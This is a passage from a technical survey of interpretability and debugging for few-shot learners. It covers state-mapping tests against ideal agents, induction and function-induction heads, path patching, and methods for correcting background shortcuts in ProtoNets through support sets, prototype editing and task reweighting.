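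$$D_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\phi(s_t^{\text{network}})-s_t^{\text{ideal}}\big\|^2.$$

5. Put the translated state into the ideal agent, compute its output, and compare this with the network's own output. For predictions, the output error $D_o$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For slot machines, it is the difference in reward.
6. Repeat the test in the other direction, translating the ideal agent's states and putting them into the network.

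The reversed test is harder because the ideal agent's few numbers can't fill a state of 64 or 512 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues therefore set the remaining directions to their average values.

In both directions, the receiving agent uses the translated state only to compute its output for the current step, so the test could miss small errors that would build up over many steps. A stricter test would insert the translated state halfway through an episode and let the agent run to the end.

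### How closely the networks matched the ideal agent

The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents on all 14 problems. Separately trained copies differed early in training but later converged on the same behaviour.

Translating the network's states into the ideal agent's also worked well, with low state errors in almost all cases and low output errors for both kinds of problem. Translating in the other direction sometimes produced substantial output errors. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more information than it needs. For example, it may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, whereas the ideal agent is in the same state after both.

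A simple case shows why this would affect only one direction. Suppose a network stores the number of heads, the number of tails and the most recent flip. We can translate its state into the ideal agent's by dropping the most recent flip. In reverse, the ideal agent's single state for two heads and one tail corresponds to two network states, one where the last flip was heads and one where it was tails. A translator trained to minimise squared error will produce an average of the two. The network never enters that state by itself, so its output from there may be wrong.

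The compression may also be partly responsible. The directions it kept accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states, and the discarded directions may still have affected the output. To check, a researcher could set the discarded directions in the network's own states to their averages, without any translation, and measure how much the output changes.

The output comparison was essential because, on the slot-machine problems, the state error was often about as low for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the size of the hidden state. Even with random weights, a large recurrent network tends to enter a different state for every history, and a flexible translator can recover the ideal state from that. The state error alone, like a probe, therefore shows what a network encodes but not what it uses.

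| Network's states put into ideal agent | Ideal states put into network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors low | Both errors low | The two agents remember the same information in different forms |
| Both errors low | Output error high | The network also stores unnecessary details, or the inserted states are unnatural for it |
| State error low, output error high | Any result | The information is present, but the network does not use it as the ideal agent would |
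| State error high | Any result | The network has lost information, or the translator is too weak to find it |

### Good behaviour without a readable belief state

Kuo and colleagues applied the state-mapping test to a wider range of problems and compared two ways of training the agent. The standard agent, RL² with a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units between its memory and its output, learned only from reward.

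The predictive agent had a memory and a narrow layer of the same sizes, but these were trained to predict the next observation and reward. A separate small network chose actions using only the narrow layer. This second network was trained to maximize reward, but the memory was not. A penalty discouraged the narrow layer from changing more than the new evidence required.

| Problem | What the ideal agent remembers | Standard agent's score | Predictive agent's score |
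|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot-machine arms | Pulls and wins for each arm | Near the best possible | Near the best possible |
| Two arms whose odds change | The probability that each arm is in its first state | Near the best possible | Near the best possible |
| Tiger | The probability that the tiger is on the left | Near the best possible | Near the best possible |
| Tiger that moves | The same, allowing for movement | Falls short when sounds are 70% accurate | Near the best possible |
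| Ten arms and an informative eleventh | The probability that each arm is the best one | Falls short | Near the best possible |
| Cart looking for a hidden goal | The probability that the goal is at one end | Near the best possible | Near the best possible |

On most of these problems the standard agent behaved almost perfectly, but its internal states did not match the ideal belief states well. When Kuo and colleagues translated the ideal states into the agents' memory layers, the errors were high for both agents. When they translated the ideal states into the narrow layer, the predictive agent had a lower error than the standard agent on every type of problem. The standard agent had a narrow layer of the same size, so neither good behaviour nor a narrow layer guaranteed a readable belief state.

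The eleven-armed bandit problem shows where learning from reward alone can fail. One of the first ten arms gives 5 points and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives 0.55 on average, and the exact amount identifies the best arm (0.3 points means the third arm). With six pulls, an agent that starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the best one collects about 25.6 points on average, compared with 14.4 for an agent that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the best. The standard agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use the information consistently.

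Kuo and colleagues argue that better belief states also help agents cope with new conditions. They trained both agents on the moving tiger task with 70% accurate sounds, then tested them with 80% accurate sounds without further training. The predictive agent averaged −15.94 points and the standard agent −25.56. However, the standard agent also scored worse in the training conditions, and the result would be more convincing if the two had scored equally there.

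Adding a prediction task is a practical way to make a model's memory easier to read, but only for developers who can still choose how to train the model. The task increased training time by 30% to 40%, though it barely affected the time needed to run the finished agent.

### How an induction head copies a label

Researchers usually can't compare a language model with an ideal agent, because nobody can list the tasks people might give the model and how probable each one is. They instead look for the parts of the network that carry out a particular rule.

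Many of these parts are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the input to later ones. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies one in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model received pairs of items and labels, followed by an item whose label it had to supply.

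Suppose the input is "heron 7, robin 2, heron", and the correct answer is 7.

1. In the first layer, each label's position attends to the item just before it. The position of the 7 now also contains "heron", and the position of the 2 contains "robin".
2. In the second layer, the final "heron" attends to the position that contains a matching "heron", and copies the 7 from it.

This takes two layers because the final "heron" and the 7 have nothing in common until the first layer has linked them.

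In a simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues proved that training from zero weights on idealised data can move the weights in only 19 directions. In their experiments, only three of these mattered, one for each attention step and one for the output. When they restricted training to these three directions, the induction head still formed, slightly faster than before. In this tiny model, we can therefore describe the learned rule almost completely.

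Copying a matching example's label is a different rule from ProtoNet's averaging, and a researcher can distinguish the two with a well-chosen query. Suppose each picture has a single number as its embedding. Class A has support examples at 0 and 10, and class B has them at 6 and 8. A query at 9.5 is closest to the example at 10, so a model that copies the label of the most similar example predicts A. The class averages are 5 and 7, so a ProtoNet predicts B. An attention head can also spread its attention over several similar examples, which gives a rule somewhere between the two.

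### Finding the heads behind an unfamiliar rule

An induction head can only repeat a label already in the input. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, investigated how language models learn a rule when they can't copy the answer. They gave models false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3. A model that has learned the rule answers 7, while one that does ordinary arithmetic answers 6.

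All six models tested could do this to some extent, and they improved with more examples. None of the test questions had an answer that appeared in the examples. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were almost perfect with eight examples.

To find out how Gemma-2 (9B) does it, Ye and colleagues used a method called path patching.

1. Run the model on ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and save its activations.
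2. Run it on the false sums, but replace one head's output with the output from the ordinary run.
3. Let this change affect only one chosen later part of the network, such as the final output, and keep everything else as it was.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from 7 towards 6.

Let $F$ be the model's score for 6 minus its score for 7, before the softmax. Apart from a minus sign, the measure is

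$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{false}}}{F_{\text{ordinary}}-F_{\text{false}}}.$$

For example, if $F$ is −3 on the false sums, +5 on the ordinary ones and −1 after the replacement, the head accounts for a quarter of the difference. The strongest of the heads that attended to earlier answers accounted for 27%.

By repeating this with different target parts, they found three groups of heads. The first group attends from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it. Ye and colleagues think these heads detect the difference between the sum the model computed and the answer in the prompt. The second group attends from the final equals sign to the earlier answers and carries over the "add one" rule. The third group, in the last two layers, appears to combine information for the output. The first two groups are arranged like an induction head but carry a function instead of a label,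 so Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads.

They then tested six function induction heads on prompts with 16 examples. The intact model answered 86% of the false sums as intended. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the ordinary run, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The six heads were therefore necessary for the unusual step but not for addition itself.

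The search for the heads used only four examples per prompt, and the model was right just 33% of the time with that many. The search could have missed heads that become important with more examples. The replacement test succeeded with 16 examples, which makes this less of a concern, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the full circuit doesn't completely reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

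In a second test, Ye and colleagues checked whether the outputs of a set of heads could make the model perform a task on a prompt that gives no sign of it, as they should if those heads encode the task. Researchers call such a transferable pattern of activations a function vector.

1. Run the model on false sums and record what each function induction head adds to the activations at the final equals sign.
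2. Write a new prompt that only requires copying, such as "2=2, 3=", to which the model would normally answer 3.
3. Add the recorded output to the activations at the new prompt's final equals sign, in the same layer as before.
4. Compare the scores of the digits 0 to 9 before and after the addition, and repeat the test for each starting digit.

If the heads carry "add one", the answer to "3=" should change from 3 to 4.

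Each head contributed only part of the rule. For a prompt ending in "3=", one head raised the score of 4 and another lowered the score of 2. A third raised the scores of all digits above 3, and a fourth lowered the score of 3 itself. When Ye and colleagues inserted the outputs of nine heads together (the original six and three with weaker effects), their combined effect was to add one. A practitioner who tested these heads one at a time could easily miss the rule.

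Replacing the heads' outputs showed that the model needed them on the false sums. Inserting those outputs elsewhere showed that they could also produce the shift without any examples of it.

Earlier researchers had found function vectors for one-step tasks such as naming a country's capital. In Llama-2 (7B), the heads they identified are all before layer 20, whereas the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later heads become active only when a task has a second step. They also cite a 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. If so, a head that copies labels early in training may do something different in the finished model, so the finished model should be tested separately.

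### When a model learns only part of the rule

The same six heads contributed to other tasks that involve a shift. Replacing their outputs lowered accuracy when the model had to add two to a sum, give the letter after the correct answer in a multiple-choice quiz, or move letters along the alphabet. The model retained some ability in the quiz and the alphabet task, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

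The most revealing case was addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. Sums without a carry, such as 60+16=76, look the same as in ordinary arithmetic. Sums with a carry differ, such as 13+35, which is 50 in base 8 instead of 48. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each type, each containing 32 examples.

| Type of sum | Example in base 8 | Correct adjustment to the ordinary answer | Correctly handled, out of 100 |
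|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 60+16=76 | None | 93 |
| Units add up to 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | Change both digits | 16 |
| Units add up to 10 or more | 25+16=43 | Change the last digit | 14 |

When they replaced the six heads' outputs, the model stopped making any adjustments. The heads therefore produced these adjustments, but the model had mostly failed to learn when to make them.

Overall accuracy would hide this. If every pair of last digits were equally likely, 36 of the 64 pairs would need no carry, so a model that ignored base 8 would be right 56% of the time. The rates in the table give an overall accuracy of about 59%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model had learned base 8 imperfectly, when in most cases it was doing ordinary addition. Scoring each type of sum separately requires only the model's answers, so practitioners should do this before examining attention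 heads.

### Signs of induction are not enough

Researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model repeated sequences and scoring how strongly each head attends to the item that should come next. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested whether a high score means the model depends on the head.

They trained four versions of a language model at each of three sizes: 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. One version trained only on natural text. The other three also trained on sequences of 20 random tokens (words or parts of words), each followed by the same sequence again in one version, by its reverse in another, and by a random choice of the two in the third. The chance of adding such a sequence before each passage of text began at 50% and fell steadily to zero. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

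At the two smaller sizes, the added sequences made strong induction heads appear about two or three layers earlier. This didn't make the models consistently better at learning from examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the closest or best version with added sequences scored within 0.3 points of the natural-text model at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

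Sabry and Belz then disabled the highest-scoring induction heads and measured the effect on the 19 simpler tasks. The first figure in each cell is the relative change in accuracy, and the second is the change after disabling the same number of random heads.

| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
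| With forward copying | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| With backward copying | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With both | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

In all 12 models, disabling induction heads hurt performance more than disabling random heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that the natural-text models depended most on their induction heads, because those models lost the most accuracy. They suggest that the added sequences produced several heads that could substitute for one another.

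The evidence for this second conclusion is mixed. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of random heads leaves a drop of 10.4 percentage points for the natural-text model, compared with 14.1 for the one with forward copying. In the smallest natural-text model, disabling random heads raised accuracy by 17%, which suggests the measurements are noisy. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had the largest drop by either calculation, but it also had the strongest early induction heads, so the sign of induction and the dependence on it appeared together.

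The choice of heads is another problem. Sabry and Belz selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which means one head per layer in models this small. In the 1-billion-parameter natural-text model, only 12 of the 30 selected heads had a positive induction score. If they disabled the same heads, the drop can't be attributed to induction alone, because the other 18 showed no sign of induction.

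The added sequences also replaced some natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the models trained with them were worse at predicting new text, with a perplexity of 14.9 compared with 14.1 (lower is better), and this may have affected the few-shot results. Still, the smaller models developed induction heads earlier without learning better from examples, which is a good reason not to treat a high induction score as proof that a model relies on copying.

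### What fails to carry over to open-ended tasks

On small problems, these methods can identify a rule in considerable detail. The state-mapping test works best when researchers know the ideal solution and can generate a representative set of histories. Mikulik and colleagues say the test could also compare two trained agents when neither is ideal, but that the main difficulty would then be covering enough of the possible histories. A match with another trained agent would explain little unless someone already understood that agent.

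Path patching needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the rule under investigation. These are easy to write for false sums, but it is hard to see what prompt would match a request to summarise a medical record. Ye and colleagues found the function induction heads on tasks where the second step is a simple shift, and they do not claim that the same mechanism handles every function. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that methods for explaining models' internal mechanisms have fallen behind the models' capabilities.

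If disabling a head in a large network changes nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't use that head or another head has taken over. Disabling groups of heads can reveal such backups, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

For image tasks, a practitioner can sometimes construct the matching pair of inputs that path patching needs. None of these studies looked for a background shortcut, but the same approach could test for one in a transformer that reads labelled pictures as a sequence.

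1. Prepare two support sets with the same birds, labels and order. In the first, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. In the second, both kinds of bird appear equally often on each background.
2. Give the model the same query after each support set, such as a waterbird on land, and keep the cases where it answers "landbird" only after the first.
3. Run the model on the first support set again, replacing one head's output at a time with the output from the second. Look for heads whose replacement changes the answer to "waterbird".
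4. Replace those heads' outputs together on new birds, and compare the result with replacing the same number of random heads.
5. Repeat the replacement on waterbirds on water, to check that the model still recognises the birds.

If the replacement corrects the model's answers on the mismatched queries without lowering accuracy on the matched ones, those heads probably carry the link between background and label. If accuracy falls on both, they may also carry information about the birds.

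## Correcting the model on one task

If a few-shot model keeps calling herons landbirds, a user will often want to correct it on the current task without retraining the shared network. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies that used explanations to repair text models. These studies adjusted the model's parameters, improved its training data, or influenced the training process. The corresponding repairs within a single few-shot task are to move a prototype, change the support pictures, or change how much each picture counts during adaptation.

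An opaque model makes it hard to know which of these will work. The model could misclassify the heron because of a poor support picture, because its embedding gives the background too much weight, or because its embedding lacks the feature that distinguishes the classes. These causes need different repairs, but all three produce the same wrong answer.

### One error with three possible causes

The ProtoNet represents each input with two numbers, the first for the object and the second for the background. Its prototypes are $(1,3)$ for class A and $(-1,-3)$ for class B. It wrongly classifies the query $(1,-3)$, an A object on B's background, as B because the query's squared distance is 4 to B's prototype and 36 to A's.

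Adding an A object on B's background, $(1,-3)$, to class A's support examples moves A's prototype to $(1,0)$. The query's squared distance to A falls to 9, but its squared distance to B is still 4, so the answer stays wrong even though the support set now contains an example identical to the query. Also adding a B object on A's background, $(-1,3)$, to class B's support examples moves B's prototype to $(-1,0)$. The squared distances are now 9 to A and 13 to B, so the model correctly classifies the query as A.

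To see why both additions matter, take prototypes $(1,a)$ and $(-1,b)$ and a query $(x,y)$. Then

$$d_B-d_A = 4x + (a-b)(2y-a-b).$$

The first term comes from the object and the second from the background. If $a=b$, the second term is zero whatever the query's background. The user can therefore cancel the background's effect by giving both classes the same mix of backgrounds, without knowing which numbers in the embedding represent them. In a real network the backgrounds will cancel only approximately, because their effect on the embedding can depend on the object in front of them.

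A poor support picture can cause the same error in the reduced-background model, which normally classifies this query correctly. Suppose A's only support picture shows the object from behind and has the embedding $(-2,0.3)$. The query's squared distances are then 9.36 to A and 4 to B. In the third case, the network ignores the object and outputs only the background number.

The table shows how each model responds to extra support pictures. Each cell gives the squared distances to A and B, followed by the answer.

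| Cause of the error | Original support set | A object on A's background added | A object on B's background added | B object on A's background added as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor picture of A | 9.36 and 4: B | 2.61 and 4: A | 2.34 and 4: A | 2.34 and 4.09: A |
| Too much weight on the background | 36 and 4: B | 36 and 4: B | 9 and 4: B | 9 and 13: A |
| No information about the object | 36 and 0: B | 36 and 0: B | 9 and 0: B | 9 and 9: tie |

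A user can try these additions in order. If one ordinary picture corrects the error, the original picture probably caused it. If only the balanced set works, the background is the likely cause. If neither works, the embedding may lack the needed feature. Balancing the backgrounds then makes the two prototypes coincide, and accuracy falls to chance even on matched queries, which the model used to get right.

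### Checking whether the feature is there at all

A user with more labelled pictures can check whether a better support set could work by training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the classes from the model's embedding. Agarwal and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-FS task on which the worst support pictures gave 2.9% accuracy. Their probe, trained on 400 pictures per class, reached 94.3%, so the embedding separated the classes and the low accuracy came from the support pictures. A user can rule out a background shortcut by testing the probe on pictures that show every class on the same backgrounds.

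An embedding can lack a feature because the model didn't need it to tell the training classes apart. *CrossTransformers* (2020) calls this supervision collapse, and *LAVA* (2022) describes a test for it. The test takes 100 pictures from each of 712 training classes and finds the ones nearest to a query image from another dataset. If most of these neighbours belong to one training class, the query's representation has collapsed to that class. This is only a warning sign, since a heron could be surrounded by training pictures of storks and still be easy to tell from a duck.

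Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that confirming or removing something a model has learned is easier than teaching it something new. If a feature the task needs is missing, the user has to change the embedding network, which affects every task.

### How much the support pictures matter

A user usually can't know in advance how much a better set of pictures would help. Agarwal and colleagues' search for the best and worst support pictures gives an idea of the possible range. These are ProtoNet's average results on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, with 400 candidate pictures per class.

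| Support pictures per class | Worst choice | Random choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69% | 53.42% | 76.46% |
| 5 | 9.53% | 70.60% | 85.33% |
| 10 | 15.39% | 75.91% | 87.31% |

One well-chosen picture per class did better than five random ones and about as well as ten. However, the search scored each choice by the model's accuracy on 200 labelled query pictures per class, and a user with that many labelled pictures would do better to put them in the support set. The last column shows that good pictures exist, but it doesn't give a practical way to find them.

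Stronger networks have the same problem. In *HARD-META-DATASET++*, Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023) developed a search at least 20 times faster, so they could look for difficult support sets in much larger collections. Across a wide range of leading methods, accuracy was consistently 20–30% lower on these sets than on ordinary tasks. The search used only one model, so the difficulty must come partly from the pictures themselves.

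Agarwal and colleagues tried to remove the sensitivity by training on worst-case support images. For MetaOptNet with a support vector machine as its last layer, this raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-FS from 9.74% to 93.47% for classes seen in training, but did not improve it for new classes, where it went from 5.27% to 4.97%.

They attribute the sensitivity to having so few examples in an embedding with so many dimensions, and prove that well-separated classes would prevent it. But for an embedding with 2,560 dimensions, their proof gives a 90% guarantee only if each class centre is about 2,690 standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes. A typical example is only about 51 standard deviations from its own class centre, so much less separation should be enough in practice. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) describes the reason for the sensitivity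 as still unknown.

### Choosing pictures that cover the variation

There is some evidence that covering the variation in a class matters more than choosing its most typical example, as people tend to do. *Meta-Learning for Data-Efficient Plant Growth Estimation via Vision Transformers and Fuzzy Clustering* (2026) grouped plant images by their embeddings and compared two ways of choosing support examples. Taking the same number from every group gave a typical error of 38.58 mm on cucumbers and 29.07 mm on lettuce, while choosing the most representative images regardless of group gave 40.89 mm and 30.30 mm. Within each group, representative images had no consistent advantage over random ones.

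*Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) found something similar for outlining anatomical structures in medical images. A program that learned to choose support images as a set did better than the other selection methods at every set size. It picked images that varied more in appearance and brightness, whereas a method that scored images one at a time picked several that looked alike.

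Choosing support examples carefully does not always help, though. *Orion-Bix* (2025) tested two models that learn from table rows given as input, using 32 support examples. Random selection that covered every class scored 3 to 5 points higher than a method that chose varied examples close to the queries. With 32 examples, a random set probably already covers most of the variation.

To correct a background shortcut, the user should cover the variation within each class and make the classes overlap. Zheng and colleagues encourage shortcuts by giving each class an attribute that no other class has. To repair one, the user does the opposite and shows every class with the same set of attributes. If the user has no picture of a waterbird in a forest, they can make one by editing, but both classes should then contain edited pictures, because signs of editing could otherwise become a new shortcut.

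### Giving bad pictures less weight

A program can also try to discount unhelpful evidence automatically. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, introduced a method called DETA++ for support sets that contain cluttered backgrounds or pictures from the wrong classes. (They are not the group that built MetaCoCo.)

1. The program cuts random regions out of each support picture and embeds them.
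2. It gives a region more weight if it resembles regions from the same class and differs from those of other classes.
3. It combines the region weights into a weight for each picture.
4. While adapting the model, it pulls the highly weighted regions towards their class prototypes and trains the model to be uncertain about the others.

DETA++ doesn't require anyone to inspect the pictures in a support set or know what is wrong with them. It improved the accuracy of six methods by 2.1–5.2% on Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets, and by 2.7–6.6% when Zhang, Song and colleagues added pictures from other classes to the support sets.

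However, the program may strengthen a background shortcut instead of removing it. If every waterbird in the support set has water behind it and no landbird does, the water regions resemble each other and differ from the landbird pictures, so the rule in step 2 rates them as highly relevant. The method is better suited to clutter that varies from picture to picture. A user who suspects that a class shares a background should balance the backgrounds in the support set first.

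### Moving a prototype by hand

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson let a person make the correction in AutoProtoNet, whose decoder turns prototypes into pictures. They photographed door knobs, frying pans, light switches, oranges and water bottles around the house, taking one support picture and ten test pictures per class. For the frying pan, they chose a picture of its back to produce a misleading prototype.

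1. The user looks at the decoded prototypes and chooses one to correct.
2. The user takes one more photograph of that class, and the encoder turns it into an embedding $p$.
3. The program computes a series of points between the old prototype $p_k$ and the new embedding,

$$(1-\alpha)p_k+\alpha p,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and the decoder turns each into a picture.

4. The user picks the picture that best represents the class, and the corresponding point becomes the new prototype.

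With the original prototypes, the model scored 80% on the 50 test pictures, misclassifying all ten frying pans and nothing else. After the correction, it scored 98%, classifying every frying pan correctly but getting one door knob wrong. Only the frying pan's prototype had moved, so the model must have classified the door knob as a frying pan.

This shows that a user can correct a serious error with one photograph and no retraining, at least when the fault is a poor support picture. The case was favourable, though, because frying pans were among AutoProtoNet's training classes and the network had already learned to recognise them. The ten pans also depended on the same prototype, so they are weak evidence about other repairs. Even if all 50 pictures were independent, 49 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to 99.9%. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson acknowledge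 that their test set is small.

### What the decoded picture contributed

The experiment did not isolate the benefit of seeing the prototype, because no ordinary ProtoNet received the extra photograph. An ordinary ProtoNet could have averaged the two frying pan pictures (equivalent to $\alpha=0.5$) or replaced the old picture with the new one ($\alpha=1$), and either might have corrected all ten pans. The user also didn't need a decoder to notice the problem, since the support photograph showed the back of a pan.

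Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found this weakness in most of the studies they reviewed. These studies only measured performance before and after the repair or compared versions of the same method. One exception compared the improvement from explanations with the improvement from labelling more examples in the same amount of time. A fair test of AutoProtoNet could include that comparison and several others.

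| What the user can do | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Add the photograph to an ordinary ProtoNet, by averaging or replacing | The value of the photograph with no decoder and no reconstruction training |
| Do the same in AutoProtoNet | Whether reconstruction training makes the embedding easier to correct |
| Choose $\alpha$ in AutoProtoNet without seeing decoded pictures | The value of letting a person choose |
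| Choose $\alpha$ with decoded pictures | The additional value of seeing the prototype |
| Spend the same time taking and labelling more photographs | Whether visual correction is a good use of time |

Each condition should start with the same support pictures and use the same extra photograph, except the last. The test would need many tasks and many users, who shouldn't see the test results while choosing. It should also include damaging pictures that look normal, like those Agarwal and colleagues found. If the decoded prototypes help users find and correct these, the decoder provides something the photographs do not.

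Choosing $\alpha$ by appearance can also correct only part of an error. In the full-background ProtoNet, suppose the user moves A's prototype from $(1,3)$ towards a new picture at $(1,-3)$. The query at $(1,-3)$ is classified correctly once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.67, but a B object on A's background is misclassified until $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.94. A user who stops at 0.8 will fix the original error but leave the opposite one.

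### Checks before and after a repair

A repair can correct one prediction without improving the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that a series of such repairs can worsen its overall performance. The following steps are designed to catch this.

1. Save the original support set, so that it is easy to undo the repair.
2. Collect fresh query pictures that show every class on every class's background, and some on a background that appears in no support picture. Set them aside and don't use them to choose the repair.
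3. Record the original model's answer and margin on each fresh query.
4. Use other pictures to find the likely cause, starting with one ordinary support picture and then a balanced set. If neither helps, check whether a classifier trained on many embeddings can separate the classes.
5. Make the repair, adapt the model again, and confirm that it corrects the original error.
6. Run the fresh queries. Accuracy should rise on mismatched queries in both directions, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, without falling on matched ones.
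7. For each class, count the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
8. Repeat the test with a control support set that has the same number of extra pictures, all on their usual backgrounds. If this works just as well, the gain came from having more examples.
9. Repeat the repair with different pictures of the same kind.

The number of fresh queries limits what the test can show. If the model gets 20 out of 20 mismatched queries right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. With 50 out of 50, it could be as high as about 6%.

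The last step matters because accuracy varies with the support examples even when they are chosen at random. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) drew five random support sets at each size and found an average standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.2 points on its accuracy measure. The spread did not shrink as the sets grew from one example to 50. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single draws has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance.

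The trained copy can matter as well as the pictures. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, developed a way to separate the two. They try different support examples while keeping everything else fixed, including the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then repeat this under many other settings. The importance of the choice of examples is

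$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{examples}}-\sigma_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_{\text{all}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{examples}}$ is the average spread caused by changing the examples, $\sigma_{\text{other}}$ is the spread of the average scores across the other settings, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the spread when everything varies. If these are 4, 1.5 and 5 points, the importance is 0.5. A positive value means that the choice of examples matters more than all the other factors together.

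For MAML, Reptile and ProtoNet, Pecher and colleagues used 1,000 runs to estimate each factor's effect, though they found that 200 were enough for stable results. A practitioner can test a repair on a much smaller scale by making it on three or four separately trained copies of the model. If the repair works on only one copy, it probably depends on something that happened by chance in that copy's training.

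## Correcting the shared model

A better support set can't supply a feature that the embedding lacks. Even when it does correct the errors, the correction applies only to that task, so the next user who photographs waterbirds only on water will get the same errors. Fixing either problem requires changing the meta-parameters $\omega$.

Correcting the shared model affects every later task, including tasks nobody has defined yet, so the developer can't test the correction on all of them. A feature that is a shortcut in one task may define the classes in another.

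The two-number ProtoNet shows the risk. Multiplying its background number by 0.1 corrected the answer for an A object on B's background. Suppose a later user wants to sort pictures by background and shows the model both objects on each background. If $s$ is the factor that multiplies the background number, the prototypes are $(0,3s)$ and $(0,-3s)$, and the squared distances from a query to them differ by $36s^2$. Without the correction ($s=1$), the model gives the right class a probability of almost 100%. With the correction ($s=0.1$), the probability is only 59%, and a little noise in the embedding could reverse the answer.

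Ren and colleagues' small ProtoNet was an extreme case of this problem, because training had erased attributes that later tasks needed. A developer should therefore keep the old meta-parameters and test the new ones on a broad sample of tasks, including some where the suppressed feature is the right one to use.

The available repairs differ most in what the developer has to know beforehand.

| Repair | What the developer must know first | What can stay unknown |
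|---|---|---|
| Reweight the training tasks | Labelled tasks on which the fault appears | The feature responsible |
| Train on marked regions | Where the relevant evidence lies in each training picture | What the model used before |
| Remove faulty prototypes | Which learned prototypes respond to the wrong thing | Where the fault came from |
| Train against detected shortcuts | A way to detect candidate shortcuts, such as captions | Which of them the model will use |
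| Change the decision rule or vary the data | A test that shows whether the result is better | Everything about the representation |

### Reweighting the training tasks

Influence scores estimate how the meta-parameters would move if a training task counted for slightly more. Mitsuka and colleagues use the same estimate to move them. For a group of tasks $G$, the update is

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \hat\omega + \xi\sum_{j\in G} I^{\text{meta}}(j).$$

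The correction is a single addition to the trained weights. Setting $\xi=-1$ approximates removing the tasks from the training data. A more negative value pushes the model further from them, and a positive value strengthens their influence.

They tested this on a MAML network with 6,469 parameters, trained on 8,192 FC60 tasks. They scored each training task by its effect on the average loss over 1,024 test tasks, then reduced the influence of the 2,048 lowest-scoring ones. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. In FC100, unlike FC60, the test classes share no broad categories with the training classes.

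| Update | FC60 | FC100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 42.9% |
| $\xi=-1$ | 66.9% | 43.9% |
| $\xi=-2$ | 67.2% | 44.4% |
| $\xi=-4$ | 67.4% | 44.9% |
| $\xi=-8$ | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Retraining without the same tasks gave 66.7% on FC60, the statistically insignificant gain mentioned earlier. The difference from $\xi=-4$ may be partly because $\xi=-4$ is a much bigger change than removal. In the earlier single-number example, removing a quarter of the items moves the answer 4/3 times as far as the formula predicts, so $\xi=-4$ would move it three times as far as actual removal. A fairer comparison is with $\xi=-1$, which gained 0.6 points against 0.4 for retraining. The retrained networks also varied more from run to run, which makes a small gain harder to detect.

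Strengthening helpful tasks worked at least as well on FC60. Raising $\xi$, which sets how strongly the 2,048 highest-scoring tasks affect the model, from 1 to 2 increased accuracy from 67.5% to 68.0%. But at $\xi=8$ accuracy fell to 59.5%, because the formula is accurate only for small changes. A developer therefore has to choose $\xi$ on separate tasks. Mitsuka and colleagues don't describe separating the tasks that guided the update from those that measured the gain, so the figures may be optimistic.

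The gains are also in ordinary accuracy, which could rise while the model still relies on a shortcut. To target a shortcut, a developer could base the update on the mismatched-minus-matched scores described earlier. The developer would need labelled episodes that expose the shortcut, but would not need to know how the embedding represents it.

### Training on regions marked by experts

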